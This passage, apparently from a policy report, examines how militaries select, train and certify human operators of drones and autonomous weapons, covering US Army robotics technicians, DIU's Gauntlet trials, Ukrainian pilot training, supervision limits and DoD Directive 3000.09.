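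This is more thorough than the screening for Patriot operators, but there is no evidence yet that it picks the right people. Lawrence does not say how many applied. Ten graduates are also too few for a useful check of whether selection scores predict later performance. With ten people, the correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and the best result for the Air Force's formula for choosing drone pilots was only 0.48.

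A test of coding and robotics also measures what candidates already know, which may not reflect how quickly they learn. To test learning speed directly, examiners could give candidates an unfamiliar robot and an hour with its manual, then change the software and measure how long they take to get it working again.

### The course and its final test

The technicians train for 19 weeks at Fort Bragg in North Carolina and at sites in Alabama. They write code, study AI, and work with ground vehicles, several kinds of drone, sensors, jamming equipment and mesh networks, in which each radio passes on messages for the others. They also build drones that navigate with their own sensors instead of GPS or radio signals, and learn to defend against enemy drones.

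Slayton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* that students must design, 3D-print and program a new robot in field conditions at the end of their training. This is a good test of whether someone can build a machine for a new problem, but a less direct test of the main job, advising group and brigade commanders. An examiner could test that skill by giving students a commander's plan that relies on a drone in conditions where the drone will fail, and seeing whether they object.

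*Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes a separate 18-week course for "integrators" at the same school. Its first class graduated in May 2026. Integrators learn enough about the networks and software to take a system apart and rebuild it for a task that standard equipment cannot do, while operators take another course on flying and maintaining drones. The integrator course ends with a two-week exercise against opponents who are free to choose their own tactics. These opponents create the unbriefed surprises that investigators wanted in Patriot crews' training after 2003.

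Wasickanin gives no failure rate for the integrators' course, and Lawrence does not say how many people started the technicians' course, so neither account gives enough information to calculate a pass rate.

The commanders whom the technicians advise also need some knowledge of robotic systems. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes a three-week trial course in which officers and sergeants plan a defence and then an attack with robots attached to their unit.

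### Why the Army prizes adaptation

The graduate said the course teaches students "with the understanding that the technology will evolve". *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) reports a similar view from the head of Special Forces training, who thinks the Army needs more than pilots and mechanics.

A soldier who has mastered one drone loses much of that advantage when the enemy jams its frequency or the manufacturer replaces the model. If a drone is jammed, a technician who understands radio links in general can look for another frequency, fit a different radio, or switch to a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

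Each software update can make operators' knowledge of a drone's mistakes out of date. If a skilled technician improves a unit's drones but does not brief the operators on the changes, the operators could become worse at judging when to trust the drones.

### DIU's call for 100 pilots

DIU wants the pilots for its Drone Dominance programme, a $1.1 billion effort to buy large numbers of cheap American attack drones. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. After the second trial, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

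Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*, reports that DIU was looking for members of any service with experience flying first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by hand while watching the camera feed, usually through goggles. DIU also planned a standing registry of these pilots so that it could call on them again. Udinmwen (2026), in *Only five months of flying experience could get you a spot*, reports that five months of flying experience could be enough for a place.

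These conditions are much looser than those for a robotics technician, which makes sense because the pilots will test drones for the third Gauntlet rather than take up a new career. Udinmwen quotes the argument that a drone which "only performs well in an expert's hands isn't ready". Most soldiers who receive these drones will not be experts, so a test flown by specialists could lead to the wrong choice.

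A hypothetical comparison of two drones shows how. The figures are hits per 100 attacks.

| Who flies | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experienced pilots | 90 | 80 |
| Soldiers with brief training | 40 | 70 |
| A force with one experienced pilot in ten | 45 | 71 |

Experienced test pilots would choose Drone A, but the force would hit far more targets with Drone B. Drone A is the better purchase only if more than three-quarters of its pilots are experienced.

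The call for experienced pilots is therefore somewhat at odds with the argument for it. Five months is a short time, but many users will have much less. The registry could widen this gap over time, because pilots who return for each competition will become more expert than the soldiers they stand in for. DIU could avoid the problem by adding beginners to every trial and reporting their results separately.

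The programme has tried before to include less experienced flyers. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that the programme's leader, Travis Metz, wanted the second Gauntlet to include them and to score how much mental effort each drone required. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* adds that service members, rather than the companies' own pilots, would fly the drones after four days of training.

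At the first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026, about 60 operators from the Army, Marine Corps and special operations forces made roughly 800 flights with drones from 25 companies. The flights included attacks on a net ten kilometres away and on targets inside buildings. After each mission the operators answered questions about the drone. Metz said answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other data.

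The answer to that question probably summarizes a flight well. It is weaker evidence of how the drone would perform with other pilots, since a pilot who has just hit the target is likely to say yes. Zoldi's account does not separate the results of experienced and inexperienced pilots, and DIU's argument depends on comparing them.

Zoldi also mentions the goal of making an average soldier competent with about two hours of training, which some companies failed to meet. Zoldi does not report how many soldiers became competent in that time or what they had to do to show it.

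### How one Ukrainian unit trains its pilots

An analyst who helps train pilots for Typhoon, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, gives a very different figure. The analyst, who uses the callsign Alex, says in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) that someone with no experience needs at least three months to reach even a beginner's standard as a pilot.

Alex says the unit was short of pilots and even shorter of motivated people. Recruits who knew nothing about radios or engineering were harder to train. Typhoon's pilots have to do some of an engineer's work at the front, because a drone may crash or stop responding when nobody else is there to repair it. Relevant prior experience probably shortens training considerably, as with the Ukrainian soldiers who learned Patriot in ten weeks.

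Training continues after pilots start flying missions. Alex tracks which frequencies Russian jammers cover and tells pilots which ones still work. When a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, the unit compares the frequency, altitude and route with those of earlier losses. This teaches pilots when their equipment is likely to fail.

The three-month and two-hour figures are for different jobs. Alex's three months, about 520 hours at 40 hours a week, is for Typhoon's pilots to learn to fly, repair and adapt a drone under constant jamming. The two-hour goal is for a soldier to learn to use a finished product. Alex's figure is also one trainer's estimate for one unit, and without a pass rate it does not show how many beginners reach the standard.

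Ukraine has a large record of combat results, which the US selection studies lacked. Its drone units submit video of their strikes and earn points that they can exchange for equipment. If Ukraine matched those records to its pilots' test scores and training, it could find out which recruits became effective. It would have to account for some crews facing easier targets or less jamming, and points for hits would still not show how well a pilot avoids hitting the wrong people.

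### Flying a drone and supervising one

Ukrainian and American pilots have mostly had to steer first-person-view drones by hand, but software is taking over more of this work. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reports that an autonomous drone won a major race against three former human world champions. The result suggests that flying skill will not stay scarce for long, although a race on a marked course tests speed and control rather than the ability to tell a soldier from a civilian.

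In the first Gauntlet, many successful attacks already used software to steer the drone in its last moments of flight. The software helps when hills, trees or jamming cut the radio link near the target, but it also means the operator must make the most important decision earlier. An operator flying by hand can turn away at the last second if a child walks into view, provided the link holds. Once a drone loses its link and steers itself, nobody can stop it, so the operator has to judge before then whether the target is right and whether the area is likely to stay clear.

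A good pilot knows how terrain blocks a signal, what a vehicle looks like through a poor camera, and how wind and a low battery affect a flight. This knowledge helps in judging whether an automated drone's plan makes sense. Fine control of the sticks helps much less. The Air Force's selection formula for drone pilots worked equally well without its joystick tests, even though those pilots were still learning to fly.

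Supervisors also need skills that hand flying does not teach. They have to compare conflicting sensor readings, notice when the software is performing worse than usual, and leave it alone when it is working well. Leaving it alone may be difficult for expert pilots who are used to being in control. An armed force that promotes its best pilots to supervise automated drones should therefore test them again for the new job.

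Manual skill still has some use as a backup, because a trained pilot can take over if the software fails over open ground while the link works. But a pilot who rarely flies by hand will lose the skill, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, so a unit that relies on this backup has to keep its pilots practising.

### How many drones one person can supervise

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate the limit, which they called fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable (its neglect time) and how long the operator needs to put it right again (the interaction time). In a common version of the formula, the number of robots one person can run is:

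1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without help and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle five drones, because the operator has time to attend to four others while the first flies alone. If jamming cuts the time each drone can fly alone to 15 seconds, the operator can handle only two.

Mary Cummings and her colleagues pointed out that this estimate is too optimistic, because drones also wait while the operator is busy or has not noticed that they need help. If each drone waits ten seconds on average, adding that time to the 15 seconds of interaction lowers the estimate from five drones to 3.4, or three in practice.

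One operator can supervise many more robots by commanding them in groups. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues studied trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots. The commander gave groups of robots a task, such as surveying a building, and software worked out what each robot should do. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The robots faced simulated opponents, so the trials do not show that one person could responsibly approve 100 real strikes.

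Supervising drones' movement and checking their targets have different limits. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check a target, eight drones that reach their targets together would need four minutes of checking, even if they flew there without help. The operator could send them at intervals, share the checks with colleagues, or approve strikes without really looking, which is the most tempting option under time pressure.

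In a piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, describes a similar problem. He served as a battalion operations officer on a deployment in which one computer near the front could take in up to 20 sensor feeds at once. A whole brigade could have hundreds of feeds. A person could handle far fewer feeds than the computer. If each of 20 feeds reported a possible target every two minutes, the crew would receive ten reports a minute, but someone who spent 15 seconds on each could check only four in that time.

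Ziller expects software to sort the reports so that people see the most important ones first. This is probably unavoidable, but the crew may never look at a real target that the software ranked too low. They need to check a sample of the low-ranked reports from time to time, or they can't tell how good the sorting is.

DIU has said it wants drones that make it easier for one person to manage several at once, but this is a goal for manufacturers, not a measured result.

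### Train experts or simplify the drone?

Ziller makes the best case for experts. He accepts that small drones are becoming easy to fly, but argues that this makes the remaining human work harder to do well. Someone still has to spot false detections, keep the network running under attack and adjust the software when the enemy changes tactics. The Army often gives this work to soldiers as an extra duty, so they lose their expertise when they move on. Ziller wants the Army to give these specialists a permanent career within infantry and armoured units and to select them for adaptability.

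Ziller's argument draws on operational experience, and Typhoon's preference for "quality over quantity" supports it. But he does not compare units that had dedicated specialists with units that did not. Experts also take a long time to replace. If a company relies on two of them and loses both, its drones may be of little use.

The main argument for simpler drones is that there are too many for engineers to fly them all. According to Zoldi, Ukraine was expected to build five or six million attack drones of this kind in 2026. Clear controls and automatic guidance let many more soldiers attack with drones, and soldiers who get little practice will forget less if they have less to remember. Poor controls can also cause mistakes that training cannot fully prevent, so manufacturers should have to fix those controls.

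Simplification may hide the drone's weaknesses along with its complexity. Two hours may be enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to learn when the target recognition fails. Patriot was also highly automated, and its soldiers later ranked incomplete understanding of the system as their most dangerous problem. A small drone can also kill the wrong people, though its warhead is much smaller.

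How far to simplify training should therefore depend on which decisions are automated. If the soldier picks the target and software only holds the drone steady, a software error will usually waste a cheap drone, so brief training may be enough. If the drone searches an area and selects a target, its operator needs to know which objects its software tends to confuse, and ought to practise on examples of its errors before using it.

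The strategies also work well together. A technician at brigade level could study failures and change the software that many soldiers use. Typhoon already does something like this when Alex analyses lost flights and passes the findings to pilots. This arrangement works only if soldiers report what went wrong, and a soldier with two hours' training may not be able to tell a jammed signal from a broken radio. Units might therefore need full-time drone pilots between the soldiers and the technician.

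The Army is creating a job for tactical drone specialists, called 15X. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reports that the Army trains about 30 of them a week in Arizona. At that rate, it would train about 1,500 a year, compared with ten robotics technicians in the first class.

Better training for unexpected events may also help ordinary operators. Halldale Group's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected* reports that SIM Factor and the Air Force Institute of Technology in Poland have begun work on a simulator that will let an instructor introduce an unexpected event during a drone mission and watch the response. The project runs until March 2029, and the drones it simulates may have changed considerably by then.

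The Army has published no results showing that units perform better with a robotics technician, and the first ten technicians have been in the job for only two months. A fair trial would give some units a technician and others the same money for simpler drones or more practice, then compare how many correct targets they hit, how many wrong ones they attack, and how quickly they recover when jamming changes. The Army could still run such a trial while technicians are scarce. That may not last long, because on 1 October, the day before the first class graduated, the acting Army secretary ordered posts for technicians and 15X specialists in "all applicable Army units".

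## Rules on operator training and a proposal to certify person and machine together

The main US rule on operator training is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the services to certify that they have trained the operators of autonomous weapons, but sets no minimum hours, test of understanding or pass mark.

### What the directive requires

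The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

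Each service must certify that it has trained operators in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

Displays must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must show the system's status. They should also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 when they readied a launcher and it fired its missile. A console warning about this would have met the requirement and might have saved the pilot.

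Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before they enter service. The officials must verify that the training, procedures and displays "have been demonstrated" to allow operators to exercise judgement. This requirement is stronger than certification because it implies that somebody has watched operators do the job.

However, the senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if their targets are equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode and the Phalanx gun seem to qualify. The services must still train and certify the operators of these weapons, but the three officials do not have to check the result. Limiting the exemption to weapons that target equipment gives little protection against misclassification, such as when Patriot's computers labelled crewed aircraft as missiles.

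The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers, under a provision recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the reports must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last, but they don't have to cover the operators.

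### What "appropriate" and "trained" leave open

The 2023 revision did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and both the Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the omission. The US government had defended the phrase in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level differs between weapons, between missions and even between functions of the same weapon.

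This is a good reason not to set the same number of training hours for a ship's gun and a surveillance drone, but it does not explain why the Pentagon does not require each service to set a standard for each weapon.

The word "trained" is also weak, because a service could arguably certify its operators from attendance records without checking whether they can recognise a wrong label. The display rule has a related gap, because it protects only "trained operators". If a crew misreads a confusing screen, the manufacturer and the training school can each blame the other.

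People also disagree about when the operator should exercise judgement. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase human "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, and that the judgement that matters comes when a person authorises force before deploying the weapon. On this view, operators mainly need to learn where and when a weapon is safe to switch on. That training makes sense for operators of a drone that will lose its radio link, but it is not enough for a Patriot crew, whose commander may have activated the system hours before a doubtful track appears.

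The directive covers only weapons, so it probably leaves out separate programs that just recommend targets. Their users can face the same problem as a missile crew. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

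On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so a new version may have changed the 2023 requirements described here.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. He was particularly worried about friendly fire and civilian deaths, and pointed out that an enemy might deceive a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident.

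The revision may also change which weapons the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need updating but not replacing. Definitions matter to operators because classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous exempts it from the senior review, and therefore from the requirement to demonstrate that training works.

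Congress has also been considering rules. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements, went to committee in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill was more specific than the House version, which mostly left the details to the Pentagon, and that it was unclear whether Congress would adopt the Senate's rules.

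### Britain, the allied declaration and the UN talks

Britain's rules are broader but no more specific about operators. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, adopted the principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to make this possible. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI in defence, set out how project teams should apply the 2022 policy's principles and required defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

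The British policy covers military AI in general, so it applies to software that recommends targets, which the US directive probably leaves out. But an examiner could not use either "appropriately understand" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decide which operators should fail.

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Its signatories agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This improves on Directive 3000.09, which does not mention automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding and, like the directive, does not set a test.

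Governments at the UN have agreed on even less about operators. In 2023 their group of experts on autonomous weapons adopted a report recommending that states, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and its area and time of operation, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. Combining training with limits on the weapon is sensible, because a crew has a better chance of supervising a weapon that can attack only a few kinds of target.

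On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Since the talks work by consensus, a common pass mark for operators is unlikely. States might more easily agree that each must set its own standard and report how it tests operators.

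### The operator as a handler

Directive 3000.09 calls for people who work with military AI to have an "appropriate understanding" of it, but does not specify how they would acquire that understanding. Wood (2026) addresses this gap in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* by proposing that armed forces treat the operator of an opaque AI system less like the user of a tool and more like the handler of a combat dog.

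Wood thinks operators can know an AI system much as a handler knows a dog, even if nobody can fully explain the system's decisions. A handler cannot see why a dog behaves as it does, but learns from long experience what it does well and when it is likely to misbehave.

The pair would begin working together while developers were still training the AI. The handler would learn what data the system was trained on, watch it make mistakes and see how the developers corrected them. The handler would also try to trick or break the system in varied conditions to find its limits. On operations, the handler would decide whether to use the system and would have to stop a strike that put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians work out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

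Trust would come from this shared experience, but not all at once. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to cover four qualities: being capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. A drone could reliably find and hit vehicles but take no account of civilians nearby. Its handler would have reason to trust its aim, but not to trust it to avoid harming civilians. Wood doubts that a machine can be sincere, and expects this to limit how far people can trust one.

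Wood does not propose a certification test or say what should end a pairing. The US Army's rules for working dogs offer a model for both. The Army certifies a dog and its handler as a team, so a dog with a new handler has to certify again. A dog that searches for explosives has to find at least 95 per cent of the samples in its test.

A hypothetical trial shows why it could be worth certifying operators and software together. Two operators each work with two versions of a target recognition program, and examiners plant 20 errors in each session. The table gives the number that each operator-software pair catches.

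| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operator 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Operator 2 | 9 | 17 |

Each operator catches 26 of 40 errors, and the two operators together also catch 26 of 40 with each version. Separate tests would therefore show no difference between the operators or between the versions. But if the unit gives version X to Operator 1 and version Y to Operator 2, they will catch 34 of 40 errors, compared with 18 if the versions are swapped.

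### Copies, updates and staff who move on

An AI system, unlike a dog, can change overnight when its developers update it. With an update every two weeks, a soldier would work with about 52 versions in two years. Recertifying the pair after each update would be impractical, but a certificate that stayed valid through every update would soon be weak evidence of how well the pair performs.

A compromise could borrow from Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon that has passed the senior review to go through it again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The same changes could suspend a pair's certificate until the operator passed a short test on the new version. A failed examination or a long absence could also suspend it.

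Staff rotation is harder to solve, and Wood does not discuss it. If the handler's knowledge is mostly a feel for the system, the army loses it when the handler moves on. Armies could keep handlers in post longer, as Hawley and his colleagues wanted for Patriot operators, or have the old and new handlers work together for some months. They could also keep recordings of the system's mistakes for the next handler to study, although this would replace some of the personal experience that Wood considers essential.

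The number of machines and operators is another problem. A dog handler usually has one dog, but one person may supervise dozens of drones, and thousands of soldiers may use copies of the same software, too many for all of them to attend its training. If the copies are identical, however, experience with one is useful with the others, and a few handlers could take part in the software's development and then teach the other soldiers.

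Copying also spreads mistakes. Wood points out that a fault in networked AI can affect many weapons at once, whereas a dog's error usually arises from one situation, and concludes that handlers must control such systems more tightly. Tighter control is hard to combine with giving each handler more machines, because knowing the software well does not give a person time to check eight targets at once.

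Wood also worries that handlers could become too attached to their machines, and cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program rather than the vehicle that carries it, so that the handler could send the vehicle into danger without losing the partner. This seems workable, as long as the unit keeps a copy of the program.

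The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on intuition. Wood expects experienced handlers to sense that something is wrong faster than they could read an explanation. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only when a situation offers regular cues and they get good feedback on their judgements. Unlike a frightened dog, which shows its fear, a program may display a wrong label exactly as it displays a right one, and a crew that rarely fires seldom learns whether its suspicions were correct. Wood accepts that handlers of AI must look for different cues, and that owners do not always predict their own pets' behaviour well.

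Trying to break the system during training would give handlers some of the missing feedback, and it is the part of the proposal most worth adopting. Examiners could then test a handler's intuition by asking which of 100 recorded decisions were wrong. If the handler did no better than a newcomer, becoming familiar with the system would have made them more confident without making them more skilled.

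Making handlers responsible for whatever the AI does could also be unfair. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, could do nothing about most of the causes. Giving handlers a say over retraining would help only if commanders and manufacturers had to act on what the handlers said.

### What an auditor could check

Unless somebody tests what operators can do, a training rule ensures only that a person is at the console. Hawley argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A service can have such a crew even when its paperwork is in order. The table compares records that might satisfy the directive's wording with evidence that operators have some control.

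| Requirement | Records that might satisfy it | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that operators are trained | Course attendance | Scores on unfamiliar scenarios with planted errors |
| Review training periodically | A dated review | Changes to the course after reported failures |
| Make displays understandable | The manufacturer's assessment | Operators correctly predict what the system will do in each mode |
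| Provide clear procedures for deactivation | A page in the manual | The time operators take to stop an engagement |

The last of these checks can show whether control is possible. Suppose a crew has 15 seconds to veto a launch. If most operators can check a track and stop the missile in 12 seconds, more practice may help the rest. If the fastest operator needs 20 seconds, training will not give the crew real control, and the commander should not use that mode where friendly aircraft are flying.

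Auditors should choose the operators at random, because a unit will otherwise send its best crew. They also need to test enough operators. Even if 20 randomly chosen operators all pass, as many as 14 per cent of the whole force could still fail. The same arithmetic applies to a weapon's errors. Every result should include the software version so that readers can tell when the result is out of date.

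The directive leaves certification to the services, which also need the weapons and the crews, so outside checks are important. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are separate from the operator training rules, but the finding is a reason to see the test scores behind a service's certificate before accepting it.
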